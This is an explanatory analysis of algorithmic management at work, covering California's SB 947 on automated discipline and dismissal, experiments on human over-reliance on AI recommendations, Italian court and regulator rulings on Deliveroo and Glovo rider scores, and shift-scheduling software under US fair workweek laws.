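While California's quota law covers the targets an employer may set, Senate Bill 947 (SB 947) covers what an employer may do when software reports that an employee has fallen short. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers in the state may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result. No other US state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

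### Which decisions the law covers

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), defines an automated decision system as a computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. The process must produce a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, that assists or replaces human judgment and materially affects people. "Data analytics" probably covers a lot of software that isn't usually called AI, including a warehouse program that ranks pickers by speed. But the law exempts calculators and databases, so an employer that applies a lateness rule in a spreadsheet could argue that it isn't using an automated decision system.

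The law does not define "solely" or "primarily". If a program finds that a picker has been too slow for three weeks and sends her a dismissal letter, the employer has relied solely on the program. If the program proposes the dismissal and a manager agrees after looking at her records, the employer has probably relied primarily on the program. If the manager had already documented several problems and the speed score was one item in the file, the employer may have done neither. In that case the law does not require corroboration or notice, so employers have a reason to describe the software as one factor among many.

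The law reduces this problem by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an employer used such a system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The Amsterdam drivers lost at first because they could not contradict Uber's account of its own review. A California employer would have to support such an account with evidence, but someone must first find out that software was involved.

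The corroboration rule does not cover decisions about pay, shifts or work assignments. It also excludes decisions about independent contractors, so it does not protect most app drivers. A union can waive the law in a collective agreement that provides its own protection from algorithmic management, and some aircraft and defence work is exempt.

### What the reviewer has to check

The reviewer may corroborate the decision with the data behind the system's output or with other relevant information. The law lists managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews as examples, but does not require any of them. The enacted text also doesn't say that the reviewer must use information from outside the system, although Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026), a consultancy's note to employers, says so.

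The difference matters in a case like the warehouse worker's idle time. A reviewer who opens the scan log will find the same 40-minute gap the software found, and can truthfully confirm it. But the log won't show that a conveyor had jammed. To learn that, the reviewer would have to ask the worker or her supervisor, which the law doesn't require.

Checking the system's own data can still catch some mistakes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), a legislative analysis of the bill, describes a company whose cameras marked delivery drivers down when other cars cut them off. A reviewer who watched the video would probably see the other car, but a count of "unsafe events" would not show it. The law seems to allow both kinds of check.

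If the reviewer concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. But the law sets no requirements for the reviewer's training, independence or time per case, so the reviewer could be the manager who proposed the dismissal.

### What the employee learns and who can enforce the law

An employer that relied primarily on the software must send the employee a written notice when it tells them of the decision. The notice must name someone to contact and state that the employer relied on the software, that a person corroborated the output, and that retaliation is illegal. It does not have to include the reasons for the decision or the evidence the reviewer used.

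The employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used. The picker could learn from this description that the program considered her scan times and idle periods, but not get the entries she needs to find the error. The law sets no deadline for supplying the description. If the case involves a warehouse quota, she may do better to request her speed data under AB 701.

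The state's labor commissioner can investigate, issue citations and order temporary relief that preserves the status quo during an investigation. Such an order might keep an employee in her job, though she learns of the decision only after the employer has made it. Public prosecutors can sue for punitive damages and an injunction. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

Employees cannot bring such a case themselves, as the law professor Robin Feldman points out in a remark quoted in SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). They can complain to the commissioner, who can choose whether to enforce the law, but the law does not entitle them to an appeal inside the company. The law provides for procedural review, not merits review, so a commissioner who finds that a reviewer did corroborate the output has no power under this law to decide whether the dismissal was fair.

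### From SB 7 to SB 947

Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, on 13 October 2025. It would have required employers to tell workers in advance about their use of automated decision systems, as HR Dive reported, and to tell job applicants as well. It would also have stopped employers from using customer ratings as the only or main input.

In his veto message, which the Assembly committee quotes, Newsom accepted that unregulated use of these systems can harm workers. But he complained that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also thought ratings could help employers reward good staff, and that legislators should address specific misuses instead of banning the practice. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) adds that he considered some uses of AI already "partially covered" by forthcoming rules from the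 state's privacy agency.

The objection to advance notice has some force, since workers would learn little from a long list of harmless tools. But without advance notice, an employee may first hear of a scoring system after she has lost her job because of it, too late to correct a faulty record. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote both bills, left advance notice and the restriction on ratings out of SB 947.

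In June 2026, SB 947 was much stronger than the version Newsom signed. The table compares the June bill, as the Assembly committee describes it, with the enacted law. The amendment history in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows the changes word by word.

| | June 2026 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Decisions | Discipline, dismissal and deactivation | Discipline and dismissal |
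| Reviewer's task | An independent investigation | Corroboration, which may use the system's own data |
| Employee's data | A copy covering the last 12 months | A description |
| Other information on request | The system's output, the supporting evidence and the vendor's name | None |
| Burden of proof | No special rule | On the employer, once someone shows it used such a system |

Legislators had removed the workers' right to sue in an earlier round of amendments. The last amendments weakened the bill in some ways but also strengthened it by shifting the burden of proof. However, only the commissioner or a prosecutor can use that shift, whereas a copy of the data would have gone directly to the worker.

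The unions that sponsored the bill argued that software already makes some of these decisions alone. They cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a job-search website, in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those, or 12% of all the managers surveyed, let it decide without human input. Those decisions included raises as well as dismissals. After the signing, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) declared victory, but its president, Lorena Gonzalez, said the measure "should be a stronger bill" in *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost.

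Employers' groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the June bill covered low-risk tools and businesses of every size, that any misstep could lead to an expensive lawsuit, and that it would discourage the development of tools that reduce bias. The final amendments addressed several of these complaints, and employers whose managers already review each case may have to change little besides their paperwork. *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), by CDF Labor Law, a firm that advises employers, still calls the duties a "significant new set of obligations" on top of existing rules. According to SmarterArticles, Danielle Ochs, another employers' lawyer, told the Guardian that the laws Newsom signed "have teeth" but that it was unrealistic to make employers jump through ten hoops for each tool.

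Newsom said the laws put people "at the center" as AI changes the workplace (*Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026)). McNerney argued that these systems need human oversight because they are prone to errors, bias and misjudgment (Kobie (2026), in *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*). Whether the oversight helps depends on how often reviewers notice the errors.

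### Experiments on people who check recommendations

People often follow a recommendation even when they have the information to judge for themselves. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen CVs for 16 occupations with help from a simulated AI. The researchers matched the CVs for quality and varied the candidates' apparent race. Without AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. The recommendations influenced even some participants who rated them as poor or unimportant.

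Much like a Californian reviewer who sees only the system's own data, these participants had no other source that might have exposed the bias. However, their choices did not affect real applicants, and a manager who has to dismiss a colleague may well take more care.

A more accurate system can make its reviewers less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 CVs and randomly varied the quality of the AI that advised them. Recruiters with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each CV and more often simply followed the AI's recommendation. This is a problem for employers, because a reviewer who has seen a system get 50 cases right has good reason to check the next one less carefully, and may miss an error.

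The experiment most similar to a dismissal gave a different result. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked people in the Netherlands to choose which teacher's contract not to renew. In three studies, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, people followed an algorithm's prediction no more than the same prediction from a human expert. The last study used civil servants. The finding counts against the idea that people especially defer to machines, but it does not show that they check either kind of advice well.

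Reviewers also overturn correct recommendations. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that had introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation made worse hires, as measured by how long those employees stayed. The study was not a randomised experiment, but it compared managers who faced similar applicants. Managers may do better with dismissals because they have usually known the employee for months, although that also makes favouritism and grudges more likely.

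In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm in bail decisions. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm in the cases where they overrode it. The other 10% did better, and the researchers found signs that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. Bail decisions are very different from warehouse discipline, but the result supports the June bill's requirement for an independent investigation.

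*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found a similar pattern. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. When people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination did better than either. A reviewer is most likely to be better than the software when the software lacks an important fact, such as the jammed conveyor.

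The order of the reviewer's work also matters. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by having them decide before they saw its recommendation. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance more than adding an explanation did. Participants liked them least, which may make employers reluctant to adopt them. An employer could similarly give the reviewer the file before the score, which SB 947 allows but doesn't require.

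### Quasi-automation and the moral crumple zone

A reviewer who approves everything can leave workers worse off than if there were no reviewer. SmarterArticles discusses two ideas from 2019 that explain how.

Ben Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, used the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which people serve as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism". The decision is still automated in practice, but rules written for fully automated decisions no longer apply to it. The Amsterdam appeal court did not let Uber's symbolic review have this effect. Under SB 947, sole reliance on the machine is illegal but primary reliance is legal, and a manager might turn the first into the second by clicking "approve". The commissioner could reply that a click corroborates nothing, but would need evidence of what the manager had looked at.

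Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". The operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. If an employee was dismissed by mistake, the company can blame the manager who signed the file, even if that manager had only a score to go on and three minutes to decide. The company may then retrain the manager and leave the software unchanged.

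SB 947 limits this effect in law because its penalties fall on the employer, but a company can still blame its reviewer internally. Reviewers who expect blame for every mistake may also make whichever decision looks safer, for example by upholding every flag that involves an angry customer. A reviewer's good will doesn't help if the employer restricts what the reviewer may consider, as Uber Eats did with the team that handled Umair Ayyub's case.

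### The cost of a thorough review

Suppose software flags 1,000 employees for dismissal and 200 of the flags are wrong, figures invented for illustration. The employer dismisses everyone whose flag the reviewer upholds.

One reviewer sees only the system's own data and overturns 10% of the wrong flags (20) and 2% of the correct ones (16). Another talks to employees and supervisors and overturns 70% of the wrong flags (140), but also 10% of the correct ones (80), because some employees give convincing but false excuses. That makes 220 overturned flags in all. The reviewer in the last row of the table also overturns 220 flags, but picks them at random.

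| Reviewer | Flags overturned | Wrongful dismissals left | True cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the system's data | 36 | 180 | 16 |
| Gathers outside evidence | 220 | 60 | 80 |
| Overturns flags at random | 220 | 156 | 176 |

The thorough reviewer prevents 120 more wrongful dismissals than the one who sees only the system's data, but misses 64 more true cases. The thorough review therefore does less harm overall unless a missed case is more than about 1.9 times as harmful as a wrongful dismissal (120 divided by 64). A missed case of slow picking almost certainly isn't, since the software will flag the worker again next month, but a missed case of violence or drunk driving might be.

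The result depends heavily on how much the outside evidence reveals. If it exposed only 40% of the wrong flags, 120 wrongful dismissals would remain. The thorough reviewer would then have prevented 60 more than the other reviewer but missed 64 more cases.

The thorough reviewer also takes longer, needing 2,000 hours at two hours a file, while the quick one finishes in 50 hours at three minutes a file. That is about 16 extra hours for each additional wrongful dismissal prevented. Most employees would think a job worth that much time, but the employer pays for it, and SB 947 appears to accept the cheaper review.

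The share of flags a reviewer overturns is incomplete evidence of the review's quality. A very low share should make a regulator suspicious if there is reason to think many flags are wrong, but a high share could come from careful work or from deciding at random. To tell which, an employer would have to reinvestigate a random sample of files, including those in which the reviewer upheld the flag. SB 947 does not require employers to do this or to record how often reviewers disagree with the software.

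## Delivery riders' rankings in Italy

In Italy, three unions and the data protection authority challenged the rules that decided which delivery riders got the best hours. By contrast, California will soon require a manager to corroborate dismissals one at a time, which leaves the rule behind each dismissal unchanged.

### How Deliveroo ranked its riders

Until November 2020, Deliveroo's riders in Italy could book work sessions each Monday for the following week. According to a court order on the system (Tribunale di Bologna, 2021), two scores determined how early a rider could start booking. The reliability score fell when a rider booked a session but didn't log in within 15 minutes of its start. The participation score counted how often the rider was available at the busiest times, from 8 to 10 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays. Both scores covered the last 14 days worked.

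| Booking opened on Monday at | Riders | Weekly hours a rider could typically book |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | The 15% with the best scores | Up to 40 |
| 15:00 | The next 25% | 13 to 17 |
| 17:00 | The remaining 60% | One or two, sometimes none |

Antonio Prisco, a rider who had been in all three groups and testified for the unions, said that cancelling some weekend sessions late had cut his reliability from 86% to 81% and moved him from the second group to the third. By his estimates, a rider who made that move would lose 11 to 16 hours of work a week.

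Riders could also log in without a booking if a session still had room. Prisco said he had never found a session with room, while Deliveroo's witness, Martino Madelli, thought there should always be a few.

### Why equal treatment was discriminatory

In December 2019 the Bologna branches of three unions in the national confederation CGIL (Filt, Filcams and Nidil) sued Deliveroo. They argued that the ranking punished riders for going on strike.

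The Italian law they relied on prohibits discrimination at work based on religion, personal beliefs, disability, age or sexual orientation. It doesn't mention strikes, but Italy's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, had ruled in 2020 that "personal beliefs" include union membership and activity. A 2019 law had extended the protection to self-employed riders, so the judge did not have to decide whether Deliveroo's riders were employees.

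An employer that refuses shifts to union members discriminates directly. Discrimination is indirect when a rule looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it.

Judge Chiara Zompì ruled for the unions on 31 December 2020. A rider who joined a strike missed a booked session, which lowered their reliability score and could also lower their participation score if the strike fell on a weekend evening. Deliveroo suggested that a striking or sick rider could log in and then turn down every order. But the app only let riders log in from inside the delivery zone, and the judge held that having to turn up for work is incompatible with striking. Cancelling well in advance would protect the rider's score but give Deliveroo time to find a replacement, defeating the purpose of the strike.

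The ranking therefore treated a striker the same as someone who had skipped a session for a trivial reason. The judge found the system discriminatory because it did not distinguish between reasons for missing a session. She applied the same reasoning to absences caused by illness, disability or caring for a sick child.

The size of the penalty would also have depended on how many other riders joined the strike. Each group was a fixed percentage of riders, so if everyone had joined, all their scores would have fallen and their order might have changed little. Strikers would have lost places mainly to colleagues who kept working, so the riskiest strikes to join were those with little support. Silvia Simoncini, a union official, testified that riders were reluctant to strike because they expected to lose future work as well as the day's pay.

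### The burden of proof and Deliveroo's defence

In an Italian discrimination case, the claimant must present facts, such as statistics, that make discrimination plausible. The company must then disprove it, or show that its rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The unions could rely largely on Deliveroo's standard contract, its website and witness testimony. They did not have to name a rider who had lost work, or prove that any of their members rode for Deliveroo.

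The main factual dispute was about late cancellations. Deliveroo said that riders could cancel up to the start of a session without affecting their scores. But its website warned that if a rider cancelled with less than 24 hours' notice, the day would count among the 14 used for the scores and might lower them. Madelli eventually accepted that this could reduce participation, though he thought it rare. Deliveroo never explained exactly how it calculated the scores, and the judge held this against the company because it was the one with the evidence.

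Deliveroo's main defence was that its riders were self-employed and free to work or not, so it had no reason to ask why they missed a session. Asking for excuses would also have made Deliveroo look more like an employer. The company also argued that the system helped riders as a whole, because a cancelled booking became available to someone else. This is a reasonable aim, since a session booked but not worked is lost to other riders and may leave customers waiting.

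The judge found that Deliveroo had not supported its claims with evidence. The company already made two exceptions, for an accident that affected consecutive shifts and for a crash of its own site. Staff then used a program to restore the rider's score as if the rider had worked. Deliveroo could therefore consider why a rider had missed a shift, but had chosen not to for strikes or illness.

### What the unions won

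Deliveroo had dropped the ranking on 2 November 2020, less than four weeks before the final hearing, and asked the judge to close the case. She refused because the company still denied discriminating and the unions still wanted a ruling and damages. But she could no longer order Deliveroo to change the system. She ordered it to publish the ruling on its website and an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*, and to pay the unions €50,000 plus legal costs, but riders who had lost hours received nothing.

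The timing suggests that the lawsuit may have influenced Deliveroo's decision to drop the ranking, but the order doesn't establish this. If the lawsuit did influence the decision, the unions achieved more for riders through the pressure of the case than through the order.

*Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021), a law journal article, describes the ruling as probably Europe's first on algorithmic discrimination. The judge's finding concerns Deliveroo's booking system, but the ruling is often misdescribed as being about "Frank", the company's algorithm for assigning orders. For example, Tania Scacchetti, a CGIL leader, celebrated that a judge had found Frank to be "blind" (VareseNews, 2021). Deliveroo told the court that Frank had nothing to do with the scores.

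The judge did not prohibit ranking riders or rewarding those who cancel early. She objected that riders had no way to justify an absence for a reason the law protects. Deliveroo could probably have met this objection by keeping the ranking and accepting excuses. Each rider would then have had to make an individual case, and strikers would have had to tell the company that they were on strike.

### What inspectors found at Glovo

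Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used a different law, the GDPR, against Foodinho, the Italian company of the delivery platform Glovo. It first inspected Foodinho in July 2019. In June 2021 it fined the company €2.6 million and ordered it to check that its algorithms for booking and assigning work did not discriminate (Wikilabour, *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021*, 2021). Six weeks later it also issued a penalty order against Deliveroo (Garante Privacy, *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l*, 2021).

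The second investigation of Foodinho began after Sebastian Galassi, a Glovo rider, died in a road accident in Florence on 1 October 2022 while making a delivery. Two days later his account received a message saying that the company had deactivated it because he had not complied with its terms and conditions. Foodinho blamed human error. An employee had closed the account by hand to stop anyone else from using it, but the software sent the same message after every change of status, whatever the reason.

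Financial police inspected Glovo three times between December 2022 and July 2023, and Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) sets out what they found. Glovo gave each rider an "excellence score" based on the last 28 days of use, and riders with higher scores could book sessions first. In Florence, the number of deliveries made up 45% of the score, customer ratings 33%, work at peak times 17% and missed sessions 5%.

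The software also stretched the results to fill the whole scale from 0 to 5. If the lowest score in a city was 4 and the highest was 5, a rider with 4.2 would end up with 1 and a rider with 4.8 would end up with 4. Small differences between good riders could decide who got the work. Foodinho said riders chose their hours freely, but its own figures showed fully booked sessions every day in Rome and Milan.

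A rider who disagreed with customers' ratings could send a "general" objection to a support team. These objections covered only the ratings, which were one of the four parts of the score. Riders could not see which customer or order a rating came from, so they had little to base an objection on. Foodinho did not tell the authority how it handled the objections or what the outcomes were.

The software also blocked accounts automatically, for example when a rider held too much cash or a document had expired. Staff checked the rider's papers before lifting the block. Foodinho recorded 53,861 blocks in 2022, about one and a half for each of its 36,545 active riders, and deactivated 6,369 accounts. Before a deactivation, riders normally had six days to reply to an email about the suspected violation, and staff could restore the account. This gave riders a real chance to respond, but their accounts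 stayed suspended in the meantime. These riders received the same standard message that had gone to Galassi's account, with no mention that the company could reverse its decision.

### Checking the company's account

Foodinho denied making solely automated decisions. It submitted an expert report that found human involvement in deactivations. The authority examined the database search behind the report. The search returned only records with a staff member's email address, so it could not have found any deactivations that the software had made alone.

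Foodinho had also said that it never deactivated riders for turning down work, a practice Italian law forbids. But the authority found deactivations in the company's data for which staff had entered "reassignments" as the reason, meaning that the rider had refused or given up orders. The inspectors also found a second rating, fixed at 4.5 for every rider in Italy, that the company could not explain at first.

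A rider appealing alone could not have found any of this. But some of the automatic checks were sensible. One looked for riders who had booked sessions for different days less than a second apart. That is good evidence of a bot, and a human reviewer might have little to add. The authority objected that Foodinho had not shown what its staff contributed in such cases.

The company also argued that it had to use standard messages because it had signed up more than 120,000 riders since 2016. The authority accepted standard messages but wanted different ones for different situations, with instructions for getting an account restored.

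In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho €5 million. It ordered the company to let riders obtain human intervention, give their side and contest automated decisions, and to train its staff and allow them to disregard the software's output. Foodinho also had to check its algorithms regularly for errors, prevent discriminatory use of customer ratings and stop penalising riders who refused orders. The authority banned the company's facial recognition checks, which were meant to stop people from renting out accounts to exploited workers. Foodinho had temporarily suspended the checks because a fault could have blocked riders without cause.

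### Whether the first order failed

In November 2024, the authority found that Foodinho had made no significant changes to how it handled riders' data since the 2021 order. The authority treated the earlier violations as an aggravating factor.

This was partly because a Milan court annulled the 2021 order in April 2022, and the Court of Cassation did not overturn that judgment until September 2023. All three later inspections took place between those rulings, so their findings do not show that Foodinho was defying an order in force. The company's conduct over the following fourteen months is more damaging to it. It drafted new messages for riders but did not introduce them, and the only concrete protection the authority credited it with was removing the fixed rating of 4.5.

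Foodinho decided not to contest the second order. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, the company said it would pay the reduced fine, and the authority gave it 90 more days to comply because the changes were technically complex. Settling halved the fine to €2.5 million, slightly less than the 2021 fine and about €68 per active rider. The number of scores and blocks that riders have since got corrected would be the best evidence of whether the second order worked.

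### Challenging a rule instead of an error

An individual appeal would have done little for the riders who went on strike in Bologna. They had missed their sessions, so a reviewer could have checked their scores and found them accurate. The unions won by challenging the rule that produced those scores. Because they sued in their own name, no rider had to risk future work by complaining.

Aloisi, in *Regulating Algorithmic Management at Work in the European Union*, argues that data protection and discrimination law reinforce each other, and that collective bodies are well placed to use both because they can pool information from many workers. The Italian cases support this. Deliveroo had to justify its rule under discrimination law, and data protection law let inspectors examine Glovo's systems.

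Discrimination law helps only when a rule disadvantages a protected group. A rider who misses a session because of a puncture has no discrimination claim, even if the penalty is just as harsh. Ordinary illness isn't a protected ground under the statute either, so the judge's remarks about sick riders may be harder to rely on than her findings about strikers. The GDPR doesn't require a protected ground, but the safeguards in Article 22 apply only to fully automated decisions.

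A ruling against one company also leaves similar rules at others in place. In November 2023, almost three years after the Bologna ruling, a court in Palermo found three of the four parts of Glovo's excellence score discriminatory: the number of deliveries, work at peak times and missed sessions. It ordered Foodinho to remove the discriminatory effects. The Bologna case took just over a year, but more than five years passed between the authority's first inspection of Foodinho and its second order. Many riders will have left the platform in that time.

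NIdiL CGIL's *Controvento* (2026), a manual for union officials, should make later claims easier to prepare. It collects the court rulings and regulators' decisions on food delivery since 2020, including those on algorithmic discrimination and transparency.

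## Shift-scheduling software in shops and restaurants

Deliveroo's riders in Italy lost good hours because of their scores, but even a shop assistant who has no score can lose hours when the software that writes the weekly schedule forecasts fewer customers.

### From a forecast to a schedule

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes how a typical retailer plans a week. Head office takes a shop's sales or customer numbers from the same week of the previous year and adjusts them for business trends and the weather. Software from the vendor Workday also applies multipliers for seasons and special events, according to its manual, *Labor Demand Forecasting*. A formula then converts the expected sales into the shop's budget of labour hours for the week.

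A program called an optimiser then fills the schedule by searching for the combination of shifts that best meets a set of goals. It has to stay within the budget and schedule employees only when they are available. It usually gives full-time staff their hours first and divides the rest among the part-timers.

Suppose a shop expects sales of $50,000 next week and budgets one hour of labour for every $125 of expected sales, the average in the Gap clothing stores that Williams and colleagues studied. Its budget is 400 hours. If the forecast falls by 3%, to $48,500, the budget falls to 388 hours, and the program has to remove 12 hours.

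The shop's scheduling program removes one four-hour shift from each of three quiet weekday evenings. The other staff on those evenings work full-time, so the program protects their hours. The three shifts belonged to Dana, a student who can only work on weekday evenings. A 3% cut in the shop's hours has therefore left her with none. A rule that nobody may lose more than one shift a week would have spread the loss, but it might have left fewer staff at busier times.

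### Why there is little to appeal

Dana hasn't been accused of anything that she could rebut. The forecast may be right, and if it is wrong, nobody will know until the week is over. She also had no claim to those 12 hours. Part-time staff can usually say when they can't work, but this doesn't entitle them to shifts at other times.

Most of the harm comes from swings in hours over several weeks. Williams and colleagues measured these by dividing the standard deviation of an employee's weekly hours by the average. The result at Gap was 0.71. Someone who works 12, 0, 20 and 8 hours in four successive weeks averages ten hours and has about that much variation. If she complained about the empty week, her manager could point to the 20 hours in the next one. Each week's schedule may be defensible, but she still can't predict whether she will be able to pay the rent.

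Unstable schedules are common in American service jobs, whether a person or a program writes them. *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?* (Schneider and Harknett, 2026), a review of the evidence on scheduling laws, reports surveys from 2023 to 2025 in which 63% of workers said the timing of a shift had changed and 15% said a shift had been cancelled. *Losing sleep over work scheduling?* (Harknett, Schneider and Wolfe, 2020) found that unstable schedules were associated with poor sleep among more than 16,000 workers.

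### The manager's power to override

Dana's best chance is to ask her manager, who can edit the schedule. Many Gap managers edited schedules because the software ignored employees' skills. Williams and colleagues cite earlier research which found that managers at another retailer edited 70% of schedules.

But managers have to keep to the budget. One Gap manager said that when a store went over its hours, an email to the whole district highlighted the store in red. A manager who can't add hours can give Dana a shift only by taking one from a colleague. Some people at Gap's head office also dismissed managers' complaints about the software as "emotional scheduling", a phrase that software vendors had promoted.

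Customer numbers explained only 30% of the week-to-week variation in Gap's payroll hours. Managers blamed much of the rest on head office, which changed deliveries and promotions at short notice. One manager had four days to find 100 to 150 extra hours of staff time before company leaders visited. Employees calling in sick also contributed. Better forecasts of customer numbers would therefore leave much of the instability in place, and store managers can't overrule the marketing department when it changes a promotion.

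Whether overrides improve results seems to depend on what information the person has that the software lacks. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes an experiment at a car-parts retailer whose algorithm recommended products to remove from its stores. The company's buyers rejected more than half of the recommendations. For 12 months, the researchers applied the buyers' decisions in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others, across more than 30,000 products. The overrides reduced profits overall, but the buyers did better than the algorithm with products whose sales were still growing, perhaps because past sales were a poor guide to demand for them.

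That experiment was about stock, but Kwon (2024) examines scheduling in *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, including how managers can raise a store's productivity by overriding an AI scheduling tool. Kwon also argues that inconsistent schedules may match staff to demand more closely but make employees more likely to arrive late or not at all. Profit and productivity don't measure whether an override was fair, since a profitable override might favour the manager's friends and giving Dana her shift back might cost the shop money.

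Employers can also restrict overrides. At Amazon, managers have bypassed software that checks warehouse staffing every few minutes and flags workers to move elsewhere. The company now plans stricter enforcement, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026), which summarises a Business Insider report. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* says the managers feared the software would leave their areas short of people. They were mainly protecting their own output, so their overrides won't always match what a worker wants.

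### The Gap experiment

Williams and colleagues tested whether a retailer could offer steadier schedules without losing money. From November 2015 to August 2016, they studied 28 Gap stores around San Francisco and Chicago. Nineteen adopted new scheduling practices and nine served as a comparison. The researchers assigned 25 stores at random, while the other three had piloted the practices and continued with them.

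All Gap stores already had to post schedules two weeks ahead. They had also given up on-call shifts, which a manager could cancel a few hours before they began. The experiment therefore doesn't show what advance notice achieves. It tested five further practices:

- an app that let employees swap shifts without involving a manager
- standard start and end times across the store
- more similar shifts from week to week for each employee
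- an informal guarantee of at least 20 hours a week for a core team
- extra staff at selected times in 13 stores where the data suggested they would increase sales

Gap's software kept producing schedules as before, and managers who adopted the practices usually overrode all or part of those schedules. So the experiment was partly a test of overrides made for a clear purpose.

Schedules became only slightly steadier, with the variation in weekly hours falling by 4% for an employee with average length of service. Most employees got no more hours. But Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022) found in their final analysis that productivity rose by 5.1%. Sales increased by 3.3% and labour fell by 1.8%, according to Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity*. The often-quoted 7% rise in sales comes from the 2018 report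 and refers to median sales.

One likely reason for the increase is that experienced employees stayed longer, although overall staff turnover didn't change. Managers also saved time. One who used to spend three or four hours on a schedule finished it in an hour and a half.

This is a large gain for such a small change in schedules, and the extra staffing may account for part of it. The stores belonged to one chain, and their managers had volunteered and knew which practices they were using. When the study ended, Gap shortened its notice period from two weeks to ten days, so it evidently saw some drawback to long notice. Williams and colleagues think retailers keep unstable schedules because wage savings appear in the accounts at once, while sales lost through poor service are hard to measure.

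### Putting a price on late changes

Since 2015, nine American local governments and the state of Oregon have introduced "fair workweek" laws, mostly for large retail and food chains. Seattle's law dates from July 2017 and covers hourly workers at retail and food companies with at least 500 employees worldwide, according to the Shift Project's *Seattle's Secure Scheduling Ordinance*.

The laws require advance notice of schedules and payment for most late changes. Workers can generally refuse hours that the employer adds late. Most of the laws also let them refuse a "clopening", a closing shift followed by an opening shift with little rest in between. The amounts below come from Schneider and Harknett's review.

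| | Seattle | New York City (fast food) | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of schedule | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Late change of timing | One hour's pay | $10 to $15 | One hour's pay |
| Late cancellation or cut | Half pay for the lost hours | $20 to $75 | One hour's pay, or half pay for the lost hours with under 24 hours' notice |
| Clopening, if the worker accepts | 1.5 times normal pay | $100 extra | 1.25 times normal pay |

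If a Seattle employer cancelled Dana's three shifts after posting the schedule, it would owe her half pay for 12 hours, or six hours' wages. She wouldn't have to prove the forecast was wrong, and the employer wouldn't have to defend it. The National Women's Law Center's *Schedules Can Work* (2026) points out that such laws allow late changes but move some of the cost from employees to employers. One manager said the extra pay was a useful incentive when unexpected gaps arose.

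A price is also easier to build into software than a standard of fairness, because an optimiser can treat the payment as one more cost. Lynn et al. (2025) note that the laws have encouraged efforts to use scheduling software to comply with them. But the price may be too low to stop an employer from cancelling shifts. An employer that cancels 12 hours of work pays six hours' wages instead of 12, so it still gains if it expects those hours to be idle. Dana loses the other six hours' wages, and perhaps what she has already paid a babysitter.

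If the forecast falls before the employer posts the schedule, the employer owes Dana nothing, however many hours she loses. Most of the laws make employers pay for late changes but not for swings in hours from week to week. New York City has gone further for fast-food workers since 2021. Their employers must offer regular schedules and can't cut a worker's hours by more than 15% without consent or a "bona fide economic reason". The exception for economic reasons brings back the need for review, since somebody has to decide whether the reason is genuine.

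### What the laws have changed

*Fair Workweek laws in the US* (Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez, 2026), the largest evaluation of these laws, uses surveys of 87,123 workers at 217 retail and food companies from 2017 to 2023. It compares changes in Seattle, Oregon, New York City, Philadelphia and Chicago with changes over the same period in places without such laws. This removes trends that affected both groups, but assumes that both would have changed in the same way without the laws.

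| Workers reporting | Before the law | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| At least two weeks' notice | 45% | +13 percentage points |
| A clopening in the past month | 45% | −8 points |
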